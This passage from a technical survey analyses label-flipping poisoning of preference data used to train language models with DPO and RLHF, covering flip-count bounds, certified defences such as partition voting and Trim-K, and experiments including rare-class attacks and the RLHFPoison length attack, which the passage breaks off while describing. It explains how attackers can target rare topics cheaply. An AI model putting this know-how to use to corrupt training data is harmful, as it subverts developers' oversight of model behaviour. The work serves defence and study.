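The simple bound assumes that all the shifts could point in the same direction. In real data they usually don't, so some of each flip's effect is wasted. Yang and colleagues give two conditions that account for this. If either holds, no set of K or fewer flips, however chosen, can bring the gradient at the target within τ of zero.

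The first is the spectral condition,

‖g†‖ − τ > √K ‖V‖.

V is the matrix whose columns are the N shifts, and ‖V‖ is its spectral norm, the most V can stretch a vector of length 1. A set of K flips corresponds to a vector with K ones and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √K, so the combined shift has length at most √K ‖V‖.

Suppose there are 50,000 shifts of length 0.2, and ‖g†‖ is 200 as before. If the shifts are spread evenly over 100 directions, ‖V‖ is about 4.5, and the condition rules out every attack with fewer than 2,000 flips. If they all lie along one line, ‖V‖ is about 45, and the condition only rules out attacks with fewer than 20 flips, so the simple bound of 1,000 is much better.

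The second is the coherence condition,

(‖g†‖ − τ)² > B² (K + μ K(K − 1)).

The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts. It is 0 if all the shifts are perpendicular and 1 if any two lie along the same line. With B = 0.2, ‖g†‖ = 200 and τ = 0, a coherence of 1 gives a bound of 1,000 flips, the same as the simple bound, and a coherence of 0.25 gives about 2,000.

But μ depends on the two most similar pairs in the dataset, so a single near-duplicate brings it close to 1. On a large preference dataset, this condition will therefore rarely improve much on the simple bound. The spectral condition is less sensitive to a few duplicates, but language-model features are correlated, which makes ‖V‖ larger than in the evenly spread case.

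A target that fails both conditions may still be unreachable. The conditions also apply to one target at a time, as does the minimum value of the linear programme.

### Tests with planted attacks

Yang and colleagues developed two search methods. The first represents sets of flips as points on a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions, and looks for a point close to the target. It tries to find the smallest set but is slow, so they used it only on small datasets. The second is greedy. It repeatedly picks the label whose shift best matches the shift still needed, until it is close enough to the target or has used up its budget.

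They tested both on pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. DistilBERT, a small language model, supplied 768 features for each answer. They set β to 1 and did not scale the features to length 1. In the 50-pair subset the longest shift was about 3.47, so the lower bound there is ‖g†‖ / 3.47.

In the 50-pair tests, the researchers picked 7 labels at random and used the sum of their shifts as the target. With suitable settings, the lattice method recovered the 7 labels almost perfectly. In a direct comparison, both methods found exactly the right 7, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy one in 0.00014 seconds. The policy trained on the flipped labels differed from the clean one by 0.224, measured as the sum of the differences in answer probabilities.

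The larger tests used 401 pairs with 10 planted flips, and the greedy method could flip up to 15 labels. It did better on pairs selected to be dissimilar (μ = 0.263) than on randomly selected ones (μ = 0.807), where it made more wrong choices as it went on. The method's proven guarantee covers only 2 flips for the dissimilar pairs and 1 for the random pairs, but it often worked well beyond that limit.

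Training on the recovered flips gave a policy only about 0.012 away from the one trained on the planted flips. Yang and colleagues compare this distance with the 0.224 and conclude that the attack moves the model towards its target. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two distances come from separate runs, and the smaller one barely changed even at settings where the lattice method failed to recover the planted flips. The researchers attribute this to the small number of training pairs, which lets different sets of flips produce similar policies.

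The targets were also constructed to be reachable. The tests show that the methods can recover a planted attack, but because the planted labels were chosen at random, the tests don't show how many flips it would take to make a model do something harmful.

Both subsets have fewer pairs than features, which makes the problem easier than it seems. If the shifts are linearly independent, as we expect here, only one set of flips reaches the target exactly, and an attacker could find it by solving linear equations. Preference datasets in practice often have many more pairs than features, and then many sets of flips may produce almost the same model.

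### A count or a share?

If a developer collects ten times as much preference data, an attacker normally has to flip ten times as many labels. Yang and colleagues don't derive this, but it follows from their lower bound.

The clean gradient g† is a sum over all the pairs, plus a term from the weight penalty. If the pairs come from one population, the sum is roughly N times G, the average gradient per pair at the target. Leaving out the weight penalty, the bound becomes

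number of flips / N ≥ ‖G‖ / (2β), approximately.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on N. If the example above has 50,000 pairs, the average gradient has length 200 / 50,000 = 0.004, and the attacker must flip at least 0.004 / 0.2 = 2% of the labels. With 500,000 pairs from the same population, ‖g†‖ is about 2,000, and the attacker must flip at least 10,000 labels, which is still 2%.

A number of flips proportional to the size of the dataset is normally also enough. If 1,500 flips reach the target on a batch of 50,000 pairs, an attacker can repeat them on each of ten similar batches and reach the target on all 500,000 pairs with about 15,000 flips.

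The argument depends on several conditions:

- The target, the features and β stay the same as the dataset grows, and the model is log-linear or has a linear reward.
- The weight penalty λ is either fixed or grows in proportion to N.
- The target differs from the model that unlimited honest data would produce. Otherwise G is zero, and ‖g†‖ grows only with the square root of N.
- The attacker doesn't accept models that are very close to the clean one. A larger dataset makes the loss steeper, so the same closeness to the target allows a larger τ. This lowers the required share, but the share still doesn't shrink as N grows unless the accepted models include nearly clean ones.

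The third condition explains an apparent conflict with the linear programme, where the rough formula for random flips grew with the square root of N. In that calculation the features were random and unrelated to the labels. The shifts from random flips therefore mostly cancelled out, and the attacker's target moved closer to the clean model as the dataset grew, rather than staying fixed.

The condition about the population matters more in practice. Suppose 500 of 50,000 pairs concern one medicine, and the attacker only wants to change what the model prefers on that topic. If the topic has its own features, the other 49,500 pairs contribute nothing to g†, because the target agrees with the clean model on them. The attacker must then flip some share of the 500, perhaps 200 labels. If a million pairs about cooking and programming are added, the attacker still needs 200 flips, but the flip rate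 falls from 0.4% to about 0.02%. The same reasoning would be consistent with the near-constant counts in some backdoor experiments, since clean data contain few or no examples with the trigger.

A large dataset therefore protects common behaviours better than rare ones. It also protects better against an intruder who can change 1,000 records unnoticed than against a contractor who supplies 5% of the labels, because the number of labels the contractor can flip grows with the dataset.

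### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

Nika and colleagues analyse a data injection attack that can consist entirely of copies of one well-chosen pair. For both RLHF and DPO, they prove upper bounds on the number of added pairs that grow in proportion to the size of the existing dataset, N. Yang and colleagues cite this as showing that the attacker needs to add a number of pairs proportional to N, but an upper bound only shows that this many pairs are enough.

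The lower bound that Nika and colleagues prove for DPO is, roughly,

3.6 λ × (distance between the target weights and the starting weights)² − N.

The lower bound on the number of flipped labels falls as the dataset grows. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10, the bound is about 360 − N for a dataset of N pairs, so it places no restriction on the attacker once the dataset has 360 pairs. The paper acknowledges this and restricts the result to small datasets or distant targets.

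The gradient argument also gives a lower bound for added pairs if the attacker's features have length at most 1. Each added pair contributes a gradient shorter than 2β at the target, so reaching the target exactly takes more than ‖g†‖ / (2β) added pairs. This is the same lower bound as for flips, and it grows with N under the same conditions. An attacker who designs the pairs can get closer to the bound, because every pair's gradient can point in the required direction.

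### Limits that apply to every learner

The bounds so far concern one training method and one target. Research on classifiers asks how much corruption any training method could withstand, and the answer is usually also a share. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε unless the share of malicious examples is below

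ε / (1 + ε).

For an error rate of 10%, this limit is 9.1%. It applies to nearly every kind of classifier, and more data or computing power doesn't raise it.

The proof uses two possible rules that the learner can't tell apart. Under rule A, 10% of genuine positive examples are of type u, and the rest fit both rules. Under rule B, 10% are of type w instead. Each rule classifies the other's special type as negative. If A is true, the attacker supplies examples of type w labelled as positive, and if B is true, examples of type u. When the attacker controls 9.1% of the examples, the genuine special ones make up 10% of the remaining 90.9%, which is also 9.1%. The positive examples then look the same under both rules, and the attacker uses the same method to make the negative ones match. The learner has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, its error rate is 10%.

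The attacker in this model can replace an example's content as well as its label, but can't choose which examples to corrupt, because each is open to corruption with the same probability. A label flipper can choose the examples but can change only their labels. Kearns and Li contrast their limit with Angluin and Laird's result that some kinds of classifier can be learned when label errors are random and occur at any rate below 50%.

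*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the closest result for chosen flips. The attacker sees the whole sample and flips a share η of the labels. A deterministic classifier can guarantee an error rate of 2η at best, so keeping the error below 10% requires a flip rate below about 5%. In the worst case, two rules disagree on a single input that makes up 2η of the data. The attacker flips half of that input's labels, which leaves them evenly split, and a classifier that picks the wrong answer is wrong on the whole 2η.

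A classifier that answers at random on this input is wrong only half the time. Blanc proves that randomised classifiers can achieve an error rate close to η in general, and that deterministic ones can do about as well if no single input is very common.

These guarantees concern the average error. Flipping 1% of the labels may reduce accuracy by only 1%, but all of the errors could be on one topic. The guarantees also assume that a correct rule exists within a known class, which is doubtful for preferences, where honest annotators disagree.

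In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) consider an attacker who wants to change the prediction for one input. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get this input right, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N, up to a constant factor. With N = 50,000 and n = 500, the limit would be roughly 100 examples. The tolerable share would stay at about 1/n however large the training set is, so inputs that are harder to learn would be easier to attack.

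They prove the conjecture for several simple problems, including one in which every input has an unrelated label that the learner has to memorise. Label flips alone are enough in that problem, since the attacker only has to relabel copies of the chosen input. But in general the conjecture assumes a stronger attacker, who knows the distribution of clean data and can both insert and remove examples. A flip counts as one removal and one insertion, so a defence that tolerates a total of 100 insertions and removals tolerates 50 flips.

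The conjecture is also less suited to attacks that aim for general damage. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates such attacks, because different inputs may need different poisoned examples, and one set of poisoned examples may not affect them all.

Some attacks need to corrupt a smaller share of the dataset as it grows. Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical attack that replaces only about √N of the N training examples. It works when the attacker would already have a reasonable chance of success without doing anything. With a million examples, the attacker replaces roughly 1,000, or 0.1%, ignoring logarithmic factors.

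## Proofs for the defender: certified predictions and training with bounded damage

A limit that holds for every learner has to allow for the worst possible dataset. Developers can often prove stronger guarantees about their own model because they know its training data and how they trained it. Most such proofs concern classifiers and cover one prediction at a time. A recent proof for preference data bounds how far flipped labels can move a model trained with DPO.

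### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that a model's prediction on one input would stay the same if an attacker changed any r or fewer training labels. The number r is the prediction's certified radius. To change the prediction, an attacker must flip at least r + 1 labels. If the certificate is exact, r + 1 well-chosen flips are enough.

The developer computes the radius from the labels on hand, which may already include the attacker's flips. Suppose a spam filter lets an invoice through with a certified radius of 22, and an attacker flipped 15 labels before training. The clean labels are 15 flips from the ones on hand, within the radius, so a filter trained on the clean labels would also have let the invoice through.

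A certified prediction can still be wrong. A filter that lets every message through, spam included, has an unlimited radius because it ignores its training labels. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. This figure can understate accuracy under a real attack because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of flips for each test example, while a real attacker must use one set for all of them.

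*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gave the first certificates of this kind for data poisoning. Earlier guarantees covered only average accuracy.

### Random flips before training

Rosenfeld and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing, previously used to protect classifiers against altered inputs, to defend against flipped labels. In principle, the developer flips each training label at random with a small probability q, trains a classifier, records its prediction for a given input and repeats this many times. The final answer is the most frequent prediction, and p is the share of runs that produced it.

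A few chosen flips make little difference to this vote because the labels are already noisy. If two sets of labels differ in r places, their random versions overlap heavily, so a prediction that wins by a wide margin on one set also wins on the other. With two classes, the answer can't change for any

r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)).

With q = 10% and p = 99%, this formula doesn't certify even one flip. To certify six, p must be within two in ten billion of 1. A more precise calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same p, but nobody could train enough classifiers to measure a p that close to 1.

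Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid random sampling by fitting a linear classifier with least squares on fixed features. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights don't depend on the labels. They then use the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, to put an upper limit on the probability that random flips would push the sum across the decision threshold. This gives the developer a certificate with little more computation than an ordinary prediction.

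They tested the method on 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. A simple attack could change more than 99% of an undefended network's test predictions with at most 23 flips each. The smoothed classifier was correct with a radius of at least 23 on 81.3% of the test images. It used q = 0.0001, at which p must be within 10^(−184) of 1 to certify 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the smoothed classifier was correct with a radius of at least 175 on half the test images.

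These certificates require giving up some accuracy. The smoothed classifier told handwritten 1s from 7s with 94.5% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. The developer must also obtain the features without using the suspect labels. In the test with 1s and 7s, Rosenfeld and colleagues learned the features from the other eight digits.

### Splitting the data among models that vote

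*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses voting to certify deep networks as well. The developer sorts the examples without looking at their labels, divides them into k separate parts and trains one model on the labels in each part. The models then vote on every prediction. A flipped label affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote on each prediction, however badly it damages that model.

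Suppose 100 models classify a photo, and 70 vote for "cat", 25 for "dog" and 5 for other animals. The attacker gains most by turning a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead of 45 by 2. After 22 flips, "cat" still leads by 48 to 47, and a 23rd could make "dog" the winner. The certified radius is therefore 22. In general, if ties go to the leader, the radius is half the lead, rounded down.

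A label flipper doesn't change the examples themselves, so every model can learn from all the examples without their labels and use the labels only from its own part. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half the test images against more than 600 flips, or 1% of the labels, with over 93% accuracy. The smoothed linear classifier was less than 60% accurate on MNIST and certified fewer than half the images against 200 flips. On CIFAR-10, voting certified half the test images against more than 300 flips. If the attacker could also add or remove images, that number fell to nine, partly because the models could no longer share the unlabelled examples.

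A larger radius requires more models, which leaves fewer labels for each. Tolerating 300 flips takes at least 600 models, so on CIFAR-10 each would have at most about 83 labels. If a learner needs n examples to get an input right, the developer can train about N/n competent models from N examples, and their vote tolerates at most about N/(2n) flips. Wang and colleagues show that if their conjecture about the lethal dose is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by reusing each example in several models in a controlled way.

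### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Counting votes assumes that a single flip can change any model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. If each of the 100 models in the cat example needed at least three flips to change its vote, the attacker would need at least 69 flips to change 23 votes, and the radius would be 68.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses this extra information in a method called EnsembleCert. For each model and each class, EnsembleCert takes the smallest number of flips that would make the model vote for that class. It then finds the combination of changed votes that overturns the result with the fewest flips in total. This is a version of the knapsack problem that a computer can solve in time that grows with the square of the number of models.

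The harder part is finding how many flips each model can withstand. An infinitely wide neural network trained with the loss used in support vector machines makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with a particular kernel. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and this one compares how they would change the network's weights. Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) used this equivalence in LabelCert, which computes exact certificates with a mixed-integer programme. Such programmes are NP-hard in general, and according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, LabelCert is practical only with a few hundred training examples.

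Their own method, ScaLabelCert, makes the calculation easy by limiting how much any one training example can influence the support vector machine. If the limit is low enough, every example reaches it whatever the labels are. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the prediction is then just the sign of

y_1 Q_1 + … + y_N Q_N,

where y_i is the label of training example i and Q_i is its similarity to the test input. Flipping a label reverses the sign of one term, so the attacker's best strategy is to start with the terms that support the prediction most. Suppose the terms are 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to 10. Flipping the first label brings the sum to 0, which is a tie, and flipping the second brings it to −6. The attacker needs two flips, so the exact radius is 1. For a real dataset, the developer only has to sort the terms and add them up. A similar calculation works for networks trained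 with squared error.

On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues trained infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, using squared error, on features that another network had learned without labels. With 10 partitions, the median certified radius over correctly classified test images was 219 flips, whereas counting votes among 10 models can certify at most five. With 1,000 partitions, the median fell to 173.

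The comparison is between ensembles of the same wide networks, so it doesn't show an improvement on the best earlier result. Levine and Feizi had already certified half of all CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 flips. The advantage of few partitions also depends on how strongly the developer penalises large weights. In this test the penalty was high, which made each network robust on its own. With a weak penalty, the median radius rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions, as earlier work suggests.

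A single network did better than an ensemble in several tests. On CIFAR-10, ScaLabelCert certified some correct predictions of an unpartitioned network against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500 with an ensemble. In telling 1s from 7s, a single network still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. These results don't contradict the lethal-dose conjecture, which allows for a constant factor and concerns attackers who can also insert examples.

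The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's output gets closer to the infinite one's as its width grows, but the certificate doesn't cover the small difference that remains. The cap on each example's influence can also reduce accuracy, although accuracy stayed competitive in the tests.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies networks of ordinary width by computing, at each training step, a region that contains every set of weights the attacker could have produced by then. If all the weights in the final region give the same prediction, that prediction is safe. To keep the calculation manageable, the regions also include weights the attacker could not have produced, and this excess builds up from step to step. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds from a method of this type can become useless within a few training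 iterations. On CIFAR-10, that method certified far fewer predictions than ScaLabelCert.

### From images to preferences

All these tests used classifiers, mostly for images. Partition voting would also work for a single preference judgment, since choosing the better of two answers is a prediction with two classes. A developer with 50,000 preference pairs could train 100 reward models on 500 pairs each and let them vote. The vote count would determine the certified radius, as before.

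Certifying the language model trained on those votes is much harder. If every vote during training had a radius of at least r, then r flips would leave the finished model unchanged. But if one close vote changes, the language model takes a different training step and may then write different answers, so the reward models vote on pairs that never came up in the certified run. A certificate for a few thousand test comparisons therefore doesn't extend to the language model.

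### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

Yang, Xu and Lai, who analysed label flipping against DPO, propose a defence with a different kind of guarantee in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Flipped labels will still change the model, but the paper proves a limit on how much.

Trim-K ranks pairs by their impact score, s_i = β‖v_i‖, which is the length of the fixed gradient shift that a label flip causes in a log-linear model. An attacker can't change this score by flipping the label. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest, without identifying which labels are false.

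This also throws away honest labels, so Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives less weight to the top K. The pair ranked j-th among them gets the weight

exp(−(K + 1 − j)/τ),

and all the pairs below the top K keep a weight of 1. A small τ makes the method nearly the same as Trim-K, and a large τ makes it nearly the same as ordinary DPO.

To measure the damage, Yang, Xu and Lai compare two average gradients at the same weights, one from the defended training on attacked labels and the other from ordinary DPO on clean labels. They split the difference into two parts:

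- The defence's own bias is the error from removing pairs, which would be there even if every label were honest. For Trim-K it is at most (S_K + Kδ)/N, where S_K is the sum of the K largest scores and δ is the next largest.
- The surviving attack is the effect of flipped labels among the pairs that remain. It is at most Kδ/(N − K), since none of those pairs has a score above δ.

Dividing the total by the smallest curvature of the loss gives a limit on how far the attacked model's weights can be from the clean model's, however long training lasts. The limit holds for any K or fewer flips, even if the attacker knows about the defence, but it requires the weights to stay within a bounded region during training. The curvature can be very small, which makes the limit loose. Penalising movement away from the starting weights increases the curvature but adds its own bias.

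### Comparing the bound with no defence

A developer who uses ordinary DPO already has a limit on the damage. K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S_K/N, and they reach this if the K largest shifts all point the same way. The limit for Trim-K is

S_K/N + Kδ/N + Kδ/(N − K),

which is never smaller. The limit for Soft-Trim-K isn't either, because the weight it takes away from the top pairs comes back as bias.

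Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, of which 100 have an impact score of 2 and the rest 0.5. The developer expects up to 100 flips. Without a defence, the worst case is 200/1,000 = 0.2. With Trim-K, the bound on the bias is 0.25 and the surviving attack adds at most 0.056, for a total of about 0.31.

Trim-K can therefore help only if its actual bias is well below the bound. This is plausible because the bound assumes that the gradients of the removed pairs all point one way and those of the remaining pairs all point the other way. If the two groups have roughly the same average gradient, the bias is close to zero and the worst case in the example falls from 0.2 to about 0.056. But a developer can't determine the actual bias from the closed-form bound, and calculating it requires clean labels, so experiments are needed to decide whether the defence is worth using.

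### Tests on preference data

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 384 features for each answer. Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test, and set K to the true number of flipped labels, 48,000. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's answer probabilities were from those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical, and it doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

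The experiments tested three kinds of attack. One flipped labels at random, one flipped the pairs with the highest impact scores, and one chose flips to push the model towards a specific target.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
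| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did very well against flips of the highest-impact pairs, but those are exactly the pairs it removes. The remaining damage of 0.018 comes from training on less data, and Trim-K produced the same figure on clean labels when it removed 48,000 pairs. The zeros in the no-attack column come from setting K to 0, which turns the defence off.

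The targeted attack is a better test, and there Trim-K on its own did worse than no defence. Of the 48,000 pairs it removed, 20,232 had flipped labels and 27,768 did not. Adding the penalty reduced the distance to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130, so trimming contributed only about 7% of the improvement over ordinary DPO. The choice of pairs mattered somewhat, since removing random pairs instead gave a distance about 0.009 higher.

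Yang, Xu and Lai repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets. Besides Stanford Human Preferences, they used HH-RLHF, which contains comparisons of an assistant's answers, and UltraFeedback, which contains feedback from AI. The distances below cover only the two answers in each test pair, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Flip rate | Ordinary DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
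|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

At a flip rate of 30%, the penalty reduced the damage on all three datasets, and trimming reduced it slightly further. At 5%, every method with the penalty moved the model further from the clean one than the attack moved a model trained with ordinary DPO. An attacker who controls only a few percent of the labels may therefore do less harm than this defence. But the comparison measures only how far the model moved, and a developer may prefer a larger harmless change to a smaller one that the attacker chose.

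The developer also has to guess K. If the guess is below the true number of flips, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, training loses more honest data. The researchers flipped 20% of the labels and varied the assumed share from 0% to 32%. Trim-K alone generally got worse as the assumed share rose. On HH-RLHF, for example, its distance grew from 0.082 to 0.110. With the penalty, the distance on HH-RLHF stayed between 0.063 and 0.064 across that range, and on the other two datasets it fell slightly as the assumed share rose.

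This result mostly reflects how little trimming adds to the penalty, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers also chose the K that kept the model closest to the clean one on held-out pairs, and only 15 of the 36 choices were at or above the true flip rate. A real developer couldn't choose K this way, because it requires a model trained on clean labels.

None of the proofs cover a language model whose weights are all trained, because the effect of a flip then changes during training. The researchers did test a very small neural network, with eight hidden units on fixed features. At a flip rate of 30%, the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.213 to 0.141, and adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.115. With both methods, recalculating the impact scores every 500 steps reduced the distance further, to 0.106.

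### Defences against random errors

Other versions of DPO can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. Yang, Xu and Lai tested one by Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), which corrects the loss for an assumed error rate ε. If m is the model's lead for the answer marked as chosen and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) is the usual penalty, the corrected penalty is

((1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε).

If each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, this penalty equals, on average, the penalty on clean labels. Only part of the usual penalty depends on the label, and the correction multiplies that part by 1/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 30%, 70% of the labels push the right way and 30% push the wrong way, so on average 40% of the original push remains, and multiplying it by 2.5 restores the full amount.

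With 30% random flips in the main experiment, this method had a distance of 0.010, against 0.041 for ordinary DPO and 0.039 for Trim-K. But under the targeted attack, its distance was 1.079, nearly four times that of ordinary DPO, because the attacker's flips don't cancel out and the correction makes each one shift the gradient 2.5 times as far.

A method that gives less weight to pairs the model gets wrong failed in a similar way, with a distance of 1.066. It treats a surprising label as probably a mistake. Once training has begun to fit the attacker's labels, the genuine labels that contradict them become surprising, so the method gives them less weight.

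Two methods designed for differences between the training population and later users were steadier. Under the targeted attack, their distances from the clean model were 0.103 and 0.107, slightly better than Trim-K with the penalty. But their distances were already about 0.09 without an attack, nearly as large as under the attack.

Adversarial training trains a model on deliberately altered data to prepare it for attacks. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) apply it to label poisoning. Unlike the corrections for random errors, it accounts for an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. But Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that adversarial training, like label sanitisation, often relies on heuristics, and that attackers who adapt to such defences have defeated them.

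## Controlled experiments: how many flips changed trained models

In experiments, researchers have taken control of one behaviour of a model by flipping 0.3% of its training labels, but flipping 20% of the labels barely affected other models. Much of the difference comes from which labels they flipped and how much uncorrupted data was relevant to the behaviour they wanted to change.

### Random flips

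The simplest attack is to change labels at random. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, using 8,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 8,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. They gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the images a random wrong label, trained three standard classifiers on the result and tested them on 2,000 correctly labeled images.

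At the highest rate, 1,600 labels were flipped. The accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, fell from 90.1% to 83.0% on MNIST and by 5 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST. The accuracy of a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on each image, hardly changed. It fell from 94.8% to 94.0% on MNIST, a loss of 15 correctly classified test images, and the loss on Fashion-MNIST was only 4 images.

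Random flips leave the correct label far more common than any single wrong one. If 20% of the sevens get a random wrong label, 80% still have the right one, and each of the nine wrong digits gets only about 2%. A classifier that goes by the majority label among similar images will still recognise a seven. An attacker could mislead it much more easily by choosing the 20% of sevens that look most like ones and relabelling them as ones.

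Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so small differences in their results may be chance. For instance, a linear support vector machine lost 6.6 points on Fashion-MNIST at a flip rate of 10% but 6.0 points at 20%.

The same paper also tested a backdoor attack for comparison. Stamping a small white square on 400 training images and relabelling them all as class 0 made every classifier assign at least 96.7% of other images with the square to class 0. An attacker who can only change labels can't add the square, but the result shows how much effect 400 wrong labels can have when they all link the same feature to the same class.

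### Flips within one rare class

An attacker who wants to cause one particular error may need to flip very few labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles from the sound they make at junctions in Melbourne. The dataset has about 9,600 clips in six classes. Cars make up 84% of it and trucks less than 3%. Dahme picked 48 truck clips at random from the training data and relabelled them as cars, without changing the audio. The network then classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, on average over three training runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

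The 48 labels are 0.5% of all the clips but 26% of the roughly 182 truck clips in the training data. The 26% figure is a better guide to how hard the attack is, because adding another 9,600 car clips would halve the overall flip rate while the attacker would still have to change only about 48 labels.

Dahme also explains why overall accuracy hides the damage. If a class makes up a share β of the test data and the other classes are unaffected, getting every example in that class wrong lowers accuracy by at most β. For trucks, the limit is 2.7 percentage points. Likewise, if 1% of a reward model's test comparisons concern one medicine, getting all of them wrong lowers its accuracy by at most one percentage point. A developer who measures accuracy separately for each class or topic would notice the damage, as long as the test labels are correct.

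A second version of the attack added a trigger, a bright square in the corner of each relabelled clip's spectrogram (the picture of the sound that the network receives). The network classified 94.9% of trucks as cars with or without the square, so the changed labels alone caused the errors.

The argument about rare classes is sound, but the figure of 48 flips is less certain. The percentages fit a test set of only 39 trucks. Doubling the flips to 96 did not raise the error rate, and the results for a flip rate of 2% list 192 relabelled truck clips, more than the training data contained. It is also puzzling that overall accuracy didn't fall when the attacked network classified nearly all trucks as cars, since Dahme reports that the clean network classified almost none that way. If the clean network had recognised most trucks, accuracy should have dropped by more than 2 points. The clean network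 may already have confused trucks with some other class, or the attacked network may have done better on the other classes by chance.

### New flips in every training round

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who picks new flips in every round of distributed training instead of choosing them all in advance. In this setup, many workers compute gradients on their own examples and a server averages them. The attacker controls some of the examples and sees the model's current weights.

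The attacker wants the average gradient to agree as little as possible with the honest one. Let g_c be the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class c. Changing the label on an example with features x from class y to class c reduces the agreement by an amount proportional to

(g_c − g_y) · x.

These amounts add up across examples, so the attacker can score each label separately and flip those with the highest positive scores until the budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other set of flips within the budget reduces the agreement more in that round, provided the classifier is linear and the server takes a plain average. The older attacks on support vector machines couldn't choose flips this way because they required predicting the finished model. This attack optimizes each round separately, so its flips may not be the best choice over the whole of training.

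On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips, both for a linear classifier and for a two-layer network, which the proof doesn't cover.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also distinguished the share of examples the attacker controls from the share of those that the attacker flips. The flip rate is the product of the two, so an attacker who controls 10% of the examples and flips them all has the same flip rate as one who controls 50% and flips a fifth of them. In a test with the digits 0 and 1, wider control was often more damaging at the same flip rate, because the attacker could choose which labels to flip from a larger pool. By this reasoning, a manager at a labelling contractor who can change every annotator's labels could do more harm with 1,000 flips than a single annotator who flips 1,000 of their own.

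Some servers replace the plain average with a rule that ignores unusual workers, such as the median of the submitted values or an average that leaves out the top and bottom 10%. The attack still reduced accuracy under both rules. In these tests, it did nearly as much damage as an established attack in which malicious workers can submit any gradient. Flipped labels are hard to filter out this way because the gradients still come from real examples. On average, the attacker's gradients were less than 3% longer than the honest ones.

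These flip rates aren't directly comparable with the others in this section. A rate of 5% means 5% of the labels in each round, and the attacker can flip an image's label in one round and restore it in the next. An annotator labels an image once and can't adjust the label to the state of the model.

### A 5% attack on answer length

*RLHFPoison*, which first appeared in 2023, moved the question to preference labels. The researchers wanted a language model to write longer answers while remaining as safe as before. Longer answers cost money, because providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. The attack, called RankPoison, chooses labels in three steps:

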